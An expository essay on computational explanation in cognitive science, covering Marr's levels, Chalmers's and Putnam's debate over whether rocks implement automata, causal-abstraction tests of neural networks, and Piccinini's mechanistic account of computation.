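# Computational explanation, and whether computation explains cognition and consciousness

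## What it means to explain a mind by computation

Computational explanation, a central practice in cognitive science, explains what a mind can do by describing a computation that produces the ability. On the usual account, an animal sees depth because its brain computes the disparity between the images on its two retinas, and it locates a sound because its brain computes the difference between the sound's arrival times at the two ears. Neuroscientists explain colour discrimination and reaching for objects in much the same way. In *How Computation Explains*, the philosopher Andrew Richmond collects these cases and asks how and why such explanations work.

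The idea is older than the electronic computer. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes took reasoning to be a kind of adding and subtracting. In 1936 Alan Turing worked out what one can calculate by mindlessly following instructions. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young mathematician Walter Pitts noted that a typical neuron either fires or does not, represented these states as 1 and 0, and showed that idealised networks of neurons can perform the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. Colombo and Piccinini's *The Computational Theory of Mind* recounts this history and describes what grew out of it as a family of research programmes more than a single theory. The view was orthodox for many years, but rivals have since challenged it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, its defenders still have to explain what they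 mean by saying that the mind "computes".

### Procedures and the things that carry them out

Suppose a child adds 47 and 38 on paper. She starts with the right-hand digits, adding 7 and 8 to get 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1. Then she adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. She is following an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that solves every problem of a given kind (here, every sum of two whole numbers).

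A cash register can follow the same algorithm. Unlike the register, the algorithm has no weight or moving parts. Philosophers call this formal procedure an abstract computation, and they call the register's carrying it out implementation. Turing's theory is about abstract computation, specifically which functions have algorithms. Richmond points out that the philosophical puzzle is what it takes for a physical object like the register to compute addition.

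A finite-state automaton is about the simplest kind of abstract computation. To specify one, a theorist lists its possible inputs, internal states and outputs, and gives a rule for every pairing of an internal state with an input. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, writes each rule as (S, I) → (S′, O′), which means that an automaton in state S, given input I, goes to state S′ and produces output O′. An automaton that adds two numbers in binary, where the only digits are 0 and 1, needs just two internal states, "carry" and "no carry". It reads the numbers one column at a time from the right.

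| Internal state | Ones in the column | Next state | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| no carry | 0 | no carry | 0 |
| no carry | 1 | no carry | 1 |
| no carry | 2 | carry | 0 |
| carry | 0 | no carry | 1 |
| carry | 1 | carry | 0 |
| carry | 2 | carry | 1 |

To add 3 (binary 11) and 1 (binary 01), the automaton starts in "no carry" and reads two ones in the right-hand column, so it writes 0 and goes to "carry". The next column has a single one, so it writes another 0 and stays in "carry". No columns remain, so it writes the carried 1. The result is 100, binary for 4.

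The six rules don't specify a material. A circuit could follow them with high and low voltages, and so could a clerk who keeps a coin heads up whenever there is a carry. On Chalmers's account, the causal structure of both the circuit and the clerk mirrors the formal structure of the automaton. One can sort the circuit's physical states into two types, "carry" and "no carry", and sort its inputs and outputs in the same way, so that every rule in the table matches a reliable causal connection in the circuit. The connections must be reliable and causal because a looser definition runs into the triviality problem, the worry that nearly every object would implement nearly every computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) returns to the definition with examples from artificial neural networks, and it also grounds implementation in causal relations.

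David Marr, who studied vision, used the cash register to separate three levels at which one can understand such a device. At the level of computational theory, one says what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. At the level of representation and algorithm, one says how the device encodes its inputs and outputs and by what steps it gets from one to the other. At the level of hardware, one says which physical parts carry out the steps. The child and the binary automaton agree at the top level, since both add, and differ at the middle one. (The vocabulary is a small trap. Marr's "computational" level covers only the what and the why, while most people who speak of computational explanation also mean the steps.)

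### Predicting the rabbit

Not every computational model explains by computation. Meteorologists use enormous computations to forecast the weather without concluding that storms compute. Richmond adds that weather models often predict the weather without describing the processes that cause it, and cites a deep-learning system for multi-year El Niño forecasts. Such a model succeeds if its forecasts come true. Cognitive scientists usually want a process model, which also describes the internal steps that produce the behaviour. A process model can be wrong about those steps even if it predicts every final answer correctly.

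In *Human Problem Solving*, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell used a conjuring trick to show that someone can predict a result without understanding how it comes about. A spectator who has seen the act before can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat, but she still doesn't know how it got there. Simon and Newell applied the same standard to the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with colleagues to find proofs for theorems in symbolic logic. They said it explained human problem solving only to the extent that it found its proofs by the same processes as people do.

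By this standard, the program seemed to resemble people in two ways. Its success on a problem depended on which problems it had already been given, and it searched selectively. To find the harder proofs, it typically explored about fifty branches, whereas brute force would have required examining a number of possibilities hundreds or thousands of digits long. Simon and Newell took selective search by rules of thumb to be the central process in human problem solving. But they called the evidence slender and acknowledged important differences between the program's processes and those of human subjects. Colombo and Piccinini warn more generally that showing a machine can mimic logical inference does not show that humans reason in the same mechanical way.

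Observers can still find evidence about the steps of a computation. The philosopher Robert Cummins imagines two multiplying machines that always give the same answers. One uses the schoolroom method of partial products, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. The repeated adder takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, but the schoolroom machine does not. An observer with a stopwatch could therefore tell them apart without opening either. Psychologists similarly hope to infer the steps people use from their reaction times and errors.

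### Sufficing and explaining

Chalmers wrote his paper in 1993, though most of it stayed unpublished until 2012. He built it around two easily confused theses. Computational sufficiency is the thesis that the right kind of computational structure suffices for having a mind and a wide variety of mental properties. Computational explanation is the thesis that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognitive processes and behaviour. This second thesis is about what scientists can understand by describing a system's computation, rather than what the system has if it implements that computation.

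A computation can help explain a process without being enough to produce it, as digestion shows. A physiologist could write a detailed model of digestion, with its enzymes, rates and stages, and run it on a workstation. The model might explain digestion very well, but running it would not digest any food. Chalmers grants that a digesting gut implements some computation, because on his definition every physical system implements at least a simple one. But he argues that this computation is not what makes the process digestion, since his desktop computer could implement it without digesting anything. He thinks that cognition is different, and he accepts that if it were not, calling it computational would be no more interesting than calling digestion computational.

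It also seems that computation could be sufficient for a mind without being a good way to explain one. Suppose a table of rules described the workings of a human brain neuron by neuron, and anything implementing the table would have a mind. A psychologist who wanted to know why people forget names might still learn almost nothing from reading it. Similarly, if Anthony Chemero is right that cognitive science should study how organisms are coupled to their environments rather than internal causes, computation would be a poor framework for explanation, but sufficiency could still be true. Chalmers defends both theses from a shared premise about the causal organisation of minds, so someone who rejects that premise but accepts one thesis will need a separate argument for the other.

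(Simon and Newell also called the Logic Theorist a "demonstration of sufficiency", but they meant something much weaker. A few operations for reading, writing, storing, erasing and comparing patterns were enough to produce the performance. Whether anything that performs this way has a mind is a further matter.)

### How much "computationalism" claims

The word "computationalism" covers claims of very different strength. A weak version says that computational models are useful for studying the mind. Almost anyone can accept this, since such models are also useful for studying the weather.

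Computationalism about cognition goes further, holding that the mind, or at least the part of it that perceives, remembers and reasons, is a computing system. Its supporters disagree about how much of the mind is computational and about what kind of computation is involved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* notes that some theorists have counted cognition but not emotion as computation, and that Jerry Fodor, a forceful defender of the classical version, later thought that only peripheral processes, mostly perceptual ones, are computational. Chalmers wants a "minimal" computationalism, which does not require the brain to be a Turing machine (an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape), to follow explicit rules, or to work on symbols that stand for things. He says it could still be false, for instance if cognition depended on physical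 processes that no algorithm can capture.

Computational functionalism holds that to be in a mental state is to be in a certain computational state. Recent debates have focused on conscious states in particular. In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025) proposes that consciousness is a "substrate-free functional property" of computing systems capable of second-order perception (the perception of perception). "Substrate-free" means that it does not matter what the system is made of. Fitz offers this as a hypothesis for a long programme of simulations to test, so the paper illustrates the view well but provides little evidence for it.

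Computational functionalism implies that, for the mental states it covers, being in the right computational state is sufficient for being in the mental state. If being in pain just is being in a certain computational state, then anything in that state is in pain. Sufficiency does not imply functionalism, however, because a computation might be reliably accompanied by an experience, in every material, without the experience being a computation. This is roughly Chalmers's position. One can also be a computationalist about memory and reasoning while having no view about experience.

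### What a state does and how it feels

That last combination is possible because, as Chalmers argues, there are two kinds of mental property. We characterise psychological properties by their causal role, that is, by what typically causes them and what they cause. His examples include belief, learning and perception. Seeing wet windows, for instance, can make someone believe it is raining, and that belief can make them go back for an umbrella. We characterise phenomenal properties by how it feels to have them, or, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, by what it is like. Everyday words often cover both kinds. "Pain" can mean whatever makes a person drop a hot pan and avoid the stove, or it can mean the feeling of hurting.

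On one standard model of colour vision, the visual system sums the responses of the different types of cone cell in the retina, weights the sums, adds and subtracts the weighted values, and places the result in a three-dimensional space of colours. If the model is right, it explains much of how a shopper tells ripe tomatoes from green ones. It is less clear whether it also explains why red looks the way it does. Richmond describes the algorithm as leading from the retina to a "behavioral (or phenomenal) output", but a model that explains the behaviour may not explain the experience.

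It also matters for sufficiency. If a belief is whatever plays a certain causal role, and implementing a computation reproduces that role, then implementing the computation reproduces the belief. (Some states also depend on the environment. For example, a person can know that it is raining only if it is raining.) The same inference needs a further premise for phenomenal states. David Lewis and David Armstrong would supply it by defining experiences by their causal roles too. Chalmers thinks such definitions are unlikely to succeed, and relies instead on a thought experiment in which silicon chips gradually replace neurons.

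That leaves two questions, and an answer to one may not answer the other. How does citing a computation explain what a person can see, remember or decide? And if a system implements the right computation, must it thereby have the mental state, including whatever it is like to be in that state?

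## When a physical system implements a computation

Most philosophers assume that a computation can explain a mind, or suffice for one, only if something physical carries it out. It is hard to say what that takes. The natural first answer, the simple mapping account, is that a system implements a computation if its physical states map onto the stages of the computation in the right order. In Richmond's example, when someone presses "5" and then "7" on a calculator set to add, the calculator goes from states that map to 5 and 7 into a state that maps to 12. Richmond expects that a computer scientist would give a similar answer if asked what makes something a computer.

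(Philosophers usually attribute the account to Frances Egan. She told Richmond in correspondence that she takes a mapping to be only a necessary condition for a successful computational explanation, so she may not hold the account herself.)

The problem with the simple mapping account is that mappings are too easy to find. For any rock, one can map its state during one second to 5, its state during the next second to 7, and its state during the third to 12. On this account, the rock has added 5 and 7. If its next sum is 5 + 1, the number 5 comes up again in the fourth second, so one maps the combined state "second 1 or second 4" to 5. Dividing the rock's history into shorter intervals yields longer computations, including those of whole Turing machines. The rock only has to pass through enough different states.

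John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word processor. Chalmers reads him as requiring only a mapping from states of the wall to states of the program.

If implementation required only a mapping, computational explanation would face serious problems. Cognitive scientists spend much of their time choosing between rival computational models of the same brain. In some models of colour vision, the brain subtracts the responses of different cone cells from one another, while in others it adds them. As Richmond points out, if the brain trivially did both, neither model could make a prediction of its own, and no experiment could favour one over the other. Discovering the brain's computations would also be as easy as finding a mapping for a rock, but the history of the field suggests it is much harder.

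If rocks implemented the same computations as brains, computational explanations would face a problem even if each brain performed only a few computations. Suppose a psychologist says that people can do arithmetic because their brains implement a certain addition algorithm. If a rock implements it too, the algorithm can't explain why people can do arithmetic and rocks can't. Richmond avoids both difficulties by explaining the success of computational models without defining computing. Most others have looked for a stricter definition.

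### Seven minutes in the life of a rock

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam set out to prove that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, implements every finite-state automaton. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers goes through the proof and tries to identify exactly where it fails.

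Putnam starts with automata that have no input or output, and whose only rules are about which state follows which. His example alternates between two states, A and B, so in seven steps it goes through ABABABA. He wants to show that any physical system, such as a rock, implements this automaton between 12:00 and 12:07.

His main premise is that the rock is never in exactly the same total state twice. By "total state" he means its physical condition in perfect detail, which keeps changing because the rock is always receiving radiation from its surroundings. Putnam divides the seven minutes into one-minute intervals and lets s₁ be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on up to s₇. Because no total state recurs, the sets don't overlap. He then defines a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", and maps a to A and b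 to B. Under these definitions, the rock goes through the sequence abababa.

The same method works for any other automaton without input. One lists the states the automaton would go through, in order, and labels each minute of the rock's history with the corresponding state.

According to computational sufficiency, the right computation suffices for a mind. If that is true and a rock implements every computation, then the rock has a mind. The philosopher Oron Shagrir notes that a human and a rock would also have the same functional organisation. Putnam himself concluded that computational functionalism could not be the foundation for a theory of mind.

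Chalmers thinks Putnam is wrong about what a transition is. He does not object that a is an arbitrary jumble of unrelated conditions rather than a real state of the rock. He thinks that objection would need an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states if having a mind is an objective matter, and he sees no such distinction that would support it.

### What the rock would have done

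Put exactly, Chalmers's definition is that a physical system P implements an automaton M if there is a mapping f, from P's internal states, inputs and outputs to those of M, that meets the following condition for every rule (S, I) → (S′, O′) of M:

If P is in a state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this reliably causes P to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and to produce an output o′ with f(o′) = O′.

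This is still a mapping account, but the words "every rule" and "reliably causes" make it much more demanding. A circuit that implements the binary adder uses at most three of its six rules when it adds 3 and 1, but the circuit must also be one that would have followed the rest if the columns had contained different digits. So whether a system implements a computation depends partly on what it would have done in situations that never arose.

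The rock fails this test even for the transitions it made. It went from a to b at 12:01, but if a gust of wind had hit it then, it might have gone into a state that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam argued that a determines b, given the laws of nature and the conditions at the rock's boundary. But his argument relies on the boundary conditions during the next minute as well as the present one, and these include everything that will hit the rock while it is meant to be in b. Chalmers thinks this is no more interesting than observing that the rock's next state is fixed if we fix it.

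Putnam's construction also leaves out the transitions that the rock did not make. Suppose the automaton's table contains the rule C → D, but C never comes up between 12:00 and 12:07. The construction doesn't specify which physical condition of the rock counts as C, let alone what the rock would do in that condition. It matches the rock only to a trace of the automaton, meaning the sequence of states the automaton goes through on one run, and no single trace includes many of the automaton's other possibilities.

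Putnam had anticipated a different complaint about counterfactuals, the demand that if the system had not been in state a, it would not have gone into state b. He objected that judging such claims requires a vague notion of how similar one possible world is to another. Chalmers replies that his own condition needs no measure of similarity, because it requires only that the system go into b whenever it is in a, however it got there. He compares this to the law of gravity, which would not be a law if unusual conditions made it hold only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

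### A clock, a dial and a video camera

Chalmers then repairs Putnam's construction himself. Suppose the rock contains a "clock", a part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it. He suggests that patterns of radioactive decay might work. Suppose it also contains a "dial", a part that can be put in any of many settings and stays there. Marks on the rock's surface would work. We can then describe the rock's condition by a pair of numbers, [clock, dial].

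Take an automaton with the rules A → B, B → A and C → A. The dial is actually at 1, so we label [1, 1] as A, [2, 1] as B, [3, 1] as A, and so on as the clock ticks. C never comes up, so we assign it to [1, 2], the condition the rock would have been in at the start if the dial had been at 2. From there the clock would have carried the rock to [2, 2], so we label that A, and then [3, 2] is B. Now every rule holds with the force that Chalmers asked for. If the rock were in a condition labelled C, it really would go into one labelled A, whatever the weather. (To avoid running out of states at the last tick, Chalmers assumes a clock with infinitely many states, which he thinks most continuous systems contain.)

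So every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without input, and Chalmers accepts this. He thinks it shows only that such automata are the wrong tool for describing minds. An automaton without input goes through a fixed sequence of states until it starts to repeat. A videotape of a person's life could go through the same sequence of states as the person, but only the person would have acted differently if the world had been different.

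(One might worry about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, and who seem to have minds without any input or output. Chalmers replies that for them the relevant inputs lie further in, for example at the visual cortex. If something did stimulate the cortex, their internal states would change in interesting ways.)

An automaton with input can branch, because its next state depends on the input. A rock with a clock and a dial does the same thing whatever the input, so it does not implement such an automaton. For automata with input, Putnam claimed only that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. If so, what goes on inside the system makes no difference, and functionalism turns into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

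Two automata could both output 0 for every number they receive, the first immediately and the second only after working out whether the number is prime. It seems obvious that a simple device could implement the first without implementing the second.

Chalmers shows that Putnam's original construction fails here too, since it guarantees nothing about inputs that the system never received. He again repairs it, this time by adding an "input memory" to the lazy device, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. We can then label each remembered sequence with the state that the prime-tester would be in after receiving it. The labels always change as the rules require, because each new input produces a new memory, which already has the right label. With a dial to cover any remaining states, the lazy device implements the prime-tester. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive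 but thinks we have to accept it. If people's minds depended only on which finite-state automata they implemented, two people who behaved alike would also be mentally alike, provided that each carried a dial and a video camera to serve as the input memory.

### Separate parts

Chalmers traces these results to the fact that each internal state of a finite-state automaton is a label without any structure. A brain's state, by contrast, consists of the states of billions of neurons that affect one another. He therefore introduces the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), whose internal state is a list of component states, [S¹, S², ..., Sⁿ]. Each component has its own rule, which determines its next value from the previous list and the input. Often the rule depends on only a few neighbouring components. A Turing machine becomes a CSA if we treat its head and each square of its tape as components.

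A physical system implements a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) if we can divide its internal state into parts [s¹, s², ..., sⁿ] and map the states of each part to the values of the corresponding CSA component, with similar mappings for inputs and outputs. For every rule of the CSA, being in the matching physical state and receiving the matching input must reliably cause the system to enter the corresponding next state and produce the corresponding output. Chalmers adds that each component should correspond to a distinct physical region, though he allows that there may be alternatives.

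A ring of three lamps shows the difference between describing a system as a finite-state automaton and as a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA). Each lamp is on or off, and at each step it copies its neighbour on the left. The ring has eight possible overall states, so we could describe it as a finite-state automaton with eight labels, and a rock with a clock and a dial would implement that automaton. Described as a CSA, the ring has three components with the rules S¹′ = S³, S²′ = S¹ and S³′ = S². To implement this, a system needs three separate parts that affect one another as the rules specify, which the clock and dial don't provide. For example, if the first lamp had been on, the second would have been on at the next step, whatever the third was doing.

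Finite CSAs can compute only what finite-state automata can, but they impose stricter conditions on the systems that implement them. Chalmers considers a CSA with 1,000 components, each of which can take 10 values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states, and a system that implements it must satisfy at least one constraint for each. Each constraint picks out one next state from at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states satisfies them all is therefore 1/10¹⁰⁰⁰ multiplied by itself 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times, or one in a number written as 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰³ zeros. Chalmers says the real chance is even lower, because the transitions must also be reliable.

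This is a good reason to doubt that Searle's wall runs WordStar, but it isn't a proof. Chalmers admits that we can't rule out surprises as long as we don't know the fundamental constituents of matter (perhaps every proton has an infinitely rich internal structure). The calculation also covers only the probability that one particular way of matching physical states to formal ones succeeds by luck. Someone free to try a vast number of matches has that many chances to succeed. The requirement that each component have its own region forbids most of those matches, and relaxing it brings the triviality problem back.

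Even with this requirement, a system implements more than one computation. Besides the trivial automaton with a single state, most systems implement one that cycles between two states. Chalmers's desktop computer implements a text editor, a clock program and the smaller computations that these involve. He concludes that no computation is "the" one an object performs. Our interests determine which of its computations we care about, but not whether the object implements them. Chalmers thinks this is enough, since few systems implement any given complex computation. Shagrir, however, thinks that cases where one system implements several automata at once undermine computational sufficiency, and he asks whether another theory of implementation could avoid them.

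### Swapping one state for another

Chalmers's definition specifies what must be true of a system that implements a computation, but not how to test whether it is true. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) offer a similar account with an explicit test. Artificial neural networks suit the test well because researchers can record and alter every internal state of a network, which they can't yet do with a brain.

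They first describe both the computation and the system as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value based on the values of some of the others. An intervention overrides a rule, for instance by holding a variable at 1 whatever the values of the others. The high-level model H is an abstraction of the low-level model L if we can translate states of L into states of H, and interventions on L into interventions on H, so that intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. In symbols, τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)), where Lᵢ is L under intervention i, ω translates i into an intervention on H, Run gives the values a model settles on, and τ translates states of L into states of H.

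(Both L and H are mathematical objects. So before anyone can say precisely that a brain implements a computation, they need a causal model of the brain, and the claim will only be as good as that model.)

A particularly useful kind is the interchange intervention, in which a researcher runs the network on one input but replaces some internal state with the value it takes on a different input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. A researcher suspects that it first computes x + y, stores the result in a certain group of artificial neurons, and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. She runs it on (4, 5, 6) and records the state of the group, which should hold 9. She then runs the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but replaces the group's state with the recorded one. If her hypothesis is right, the network will add 9 to z, which is still 3, and output 12.

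An output of 12 supports her hypothesis, but the output would also be 12 if the group held y + z or x + z. With y + z, for example, the borrowed value would be 11, and adding the original x would give 12. The outputs match because each number in (4, 5, 6) is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3). A swap from (2, 4, 9) would give a different output for each possibility.

| What the group of neurons holds | Output with the state from (4, 5, 6) | Output with the state from (2, 4, 9) |
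|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 14 |
| x alone | 9 | 7 |
| the finished sum | 15 | 15 |
| nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The swaps are a practical way to check the counterfactual conditions that Putnam's rock failed. The group of neurons would never hold 9 on the input (1, 2, 3) if left alone. By putting it into that state anyway, researchers can see whether the state has the right effects regardless of how it arose.

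### Choosing the mappings

In the addition example, the researcher knew which neurons to examine, but a trained network rarely keeps each quantity in its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists had suggested a simple algorithm that checks the first pair, checks the second pair and then compares the results. In earlier work that Geiger and colleagues report, researchers could not find this algorithm in the network when they assigned each step to its own set of neurons. They found it when they allowed the space of the neurons' activities to be rotated.

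Suppose a quantity depends on the sum of two neurons' activities, so that neither neuron's activity determines it alone. If we plot one neuron's activity against the other's and rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the quantity depends only on the position along one of the new axes. Geiger and colleagues call a reversible redescription like this rotation a translation. They hold that a system implements a computation if the computation is an abstraction of some permitted translation of the system.

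Whether a network implements a computation then depends on which translations we permit. A rotated axis spans many neurons, so it isn't a distinct physical region of the kind Chalmers required. If we insist on distinct regions, we miss structure that guides the network's behaviour. But permitting all translations causes the opposite problem, as another example from Geiger and colleagues shows.

Suppose one circuit solves the two-pairs task stepwise, by the psychologists' algorithm, and another takes a shortcut. The shortcut circuit checks the first pair but works out the final answer directly from all four objects, without checking the second pair separately. The second pair matches exactly when the shortcut circuit's two stored results agree, so anyone who knows those results can calculate the missing step. Redescribing the shortcut circuit in terms of that calculated value gives us the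 stepwise circuit. The redescription even preserves the effects of interventions, though the interventions become strange. To imitate fixing the first pair's result, an experimenter has to rewrite the rules for two of the shortcut circuit's variables at once. Many people will feel that the shortcut circuit doesn't really carry out the stepwise algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues take that feeling seriously.

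Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the problem is general. They show that, under four assumptions, a neural network that solves the same task as an algorithm also implements that algorithm, in a sense that covers every interchange intervention, if there is no limit on how complicated the translation may be. The assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses any information about the input, that every layer has, for each possible output, some pattern of activity that would produce it, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in order.

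Roughly, if a layer preserves the whole input, a complicated enough translation can recover from it any intermediate value the algorithm would have had. If an experimenter changes that value, the translation can map the new value to some pattern of activity that leads to the answer the algorithm would now give. The argument closely resembles Chalmers's construction with the input memory, in which a device that records its inputs implements every automaton with the right input-output behaviour. In this argument, each layer serves as the record.

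The theorem brings back part of the triviality problem. It threatens the comparison of rival models. If two psychologists propose different algorithms for the same ability, and the network has that ability and meets the other conditions, then both algorithms count as true of the network. The theorem doesn't apply to rocks, because a rock doesn't solve the task.

Sutter and colleagues also tested how far the problem arises in practice by training translations to make networks match algorithms. On the two-pairs task, they compared linear translations, which include rotations, with non-linear ones, which were small neural networks. With linear translations, accuracy for the psychologists' algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network carried out the computation. With non-linear translations, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. They even reached over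 80 per cent on an untrained network with random connections.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, on a task in which a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm for this task has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the larger models learned the task, but with non-linear translations the researchers could match the algorithm to models of every size. The match was perfect when the models had random connections and could not do the task at all.

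The theorem doesn't predict this, since it assumes a network that solves the task. The most likely explanation is that the translation did much of the computing. A translation with several layers can learn a good deal during training, and what it learns then looks like a finding about the model. In the largest model, by contrast, the accuracy of linear translations rose roughly as the model itself got better at the task, and approached perfection only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear translations, but that they can't formally justify this intuition. They also found that linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even these can learn part of the task.

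Researchers also cannot assume that real systems store everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's position in the size of a pattern of activity and its identity in the pattern's direction. A linear translation does not separate position from identity. Neuroscientists must also choose whether to allow only linear translations. They commonly use linear regression to match brain activity to computational models, and critics have called this both too permissive and too restrictive.

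### Predicting the next case

In response to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that the network implements all those algorithms if we permit every translation. They think a causal explanation should let us answer questions about what would happen if things were different, and that even the strangest translation in principle provides perfect control over the network. But they deny that every true claim about implementation explains much.

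Their reason is that scientists usually want to know what a person or a network will do next, not just to understand the small sample of behaviour they have already seen. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If she does this by checking each pair and comparing the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, we will conclude that she was not using a general procedure for comparing relations. The stepwise algorithm explains her ability well only if its steps correspond to something in her that also handles new cases.

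Sutter and colleagues have some evidence that strange translations fail this kind of test. In another experiment with the language models, they trained a non-linear translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another. Its accuracy was low, so it had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than how the model picks out the right person. Geiger and colleagues cite encouraging evidence for simpler translations, from a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located by linear translations helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

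But generalisation is a matter of degree. The translations in the main experiments worked on test examples not used in training, as long as these were of the same kind. So a researcher who wants to rule out a strange translation has to decide how different the new cases should be. Geiger and colleagues' claim that strange translations are strikingly difficult to find is only partly right. Sutter and colleagues failed to find one for an algorithm that merely copies the first object before computing the answer, where accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, but they had little difficulty finding one for the psychologists' algorithm.

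The appeal to generalisation also suits claims about explanation better than claims about sufficiency. Geiger and colleagues say that good explanations depend on the goals and limitations of the people who want them, and that the right restriction on translations may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. That seems fine for predicting what a child will do with arrows, but it would be odd if whether the child has a mind depended on what a psychologist wanted to predict. Someone who thinks that implementing a computation suffices for a mind needs a restriction that doesn't depend on anyone's goals. Geiger and colleagues mention two candidates, a notion of which physical states are natural and an independent account of what a system's states represent, and note that either would have to rest on more than prediction and control.

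## The mechanistic view: computation as what a mechanism does

A pocket calculator contains circuits whose job is to turn the digits someone types into the digits of an answer, while a rock has no parts with a job. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini built a theory of computation on this difference. He wanted facts rather than interpretation to determine which systems compute.

In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini (2007) described a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to produce strings of digits from other strings by a general rule. He later widened the definition to include analogue computers, which work on continuous quantities. *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?* (Brun, Konsman and Polger, 2024) quotes the version from his 2015 book, on which a physical system computes if it is a mechanism with the function of processing medium-independent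 vehicles according to a rule. A vehicle is a physical variable, such as a voltage, whose values can enter the system, change inside it and leave.

### Rocks, planets and stomachs

A mechanism is a system of organised parts that together produce what the whole can do. Hearts and refrigerators are mechanisms, but a rock isn't one in this sense, because its grains don't each contribute something different to anything the rock can do.

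On the mechanistic view, the solar system doesn't compute. It might count as a mechanism on a broad definition, because its parts interact in an organised way to produce the planets' orbits, but it has no teleological function, meaning that it isn't for anything. A heart makes a noise and pumps blood, but biologists say only that it is for pumping, and a heart that stops pumping is defective, whereas a planet that leaves its orbit is not. Hurricanes don't compute either, because they also lack a teleological function.

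A stomach is a mechanism with a function, and it can malfunction. But its function is to break down food, and we can't say what that involves without mentioning particular chemicals. Computation is different because it is medium-independent, meaning that we can define it by differences among states that many kinds of material could have. Morse code is also medium-independent, since it works in any medium that allows short signals, long signals and pauses.

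(Medium independence is stronger than multiple realisability, which requires only that different mechanisms can do the same thing. Trains and canoes both transport people, so transporting people is multiply realisable. It isn't medium-independent, because whatever does it has to move people.)

Finally, the processing must follow a rule that relates inputs and internal states to outputs and new internal states. A device that took in digits and put out random ones regardless of its input would not be computing.

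Piccinini therefore disagrees with Chalmers, who accepts that every physical system implements at least a simple computation. On Piccinini's account, a gut does not compute when it digests food. He thinks a good theory should get the clear cases right and can then be used to decide the unclear ones, though some remain open. When a reader of The Brains Blog's *Does Computation Require Representation?* suggested that simple enzymes might compute, Piccinini replied that some people think bacteria do and that his account makes this an empirical question.

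The definition doesn't require the vehicles to represent anything. Piccinini's example is a computer that alphabetizes meaningless strings of letters. It still seems to compute, and it can put the strings in the wrong order.

### Taking the adder apart

Piccinini treats computational explanation as a kind of mechanistic explanation. To explain a capacity mechanistically, one divides the system into parts, says what each part does and how the parts are organised, and shows that the system has the capacity because of this organisation. This is how biologists explain digestion and how engineers explain a computer's ability to multiply.

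Suppose a circuit adds binary numbers one column at a time, like the automaton with the states "carry" and "no carry". One part determines which digit to write, another determines whether there is a carry, and a third stores the carry until the next column. The circuit can add because these parts do these things in this order. If the store breaks and always holds "no carry", the circuit will still add 2 + 1 correctly, because that sum needs no carry, but it will give 2 for 3 + 1. Someone who knows what each part does can predict which sums will go wrong.

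Piccinini calls such errors miscomputation. They are hard to explain on a pure mapping account, because the broken circuit perfectly implements a different automaton, one that treats each column separately, and the mapping alone gives no reason to say that anything has gone wrong. On Piccinini's account, the circuit still has the function of adding but fails to perform it. He points out that engineers work hard to prevent such failures, and thinks a theory of computation should make sense of this effort.

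An engineer can break each part of the adder into smaller parts until reaching logic gates, which perform operations such as AND and NOT. Piccinini calls these gates primitive computing components. The engineer can still explain how a gate works by describing its transistors, but this explanation no longer involves computation.

Ken, another reader of Piccinini's post, asked why the smaller processes that make up a process should affect whether it is a computation. Piccinini conceded that something without parts could in principle compute, though he called this a degenerate case. This suggests that organised parts matter more for explaining how a system computes than for determining whether it computes.

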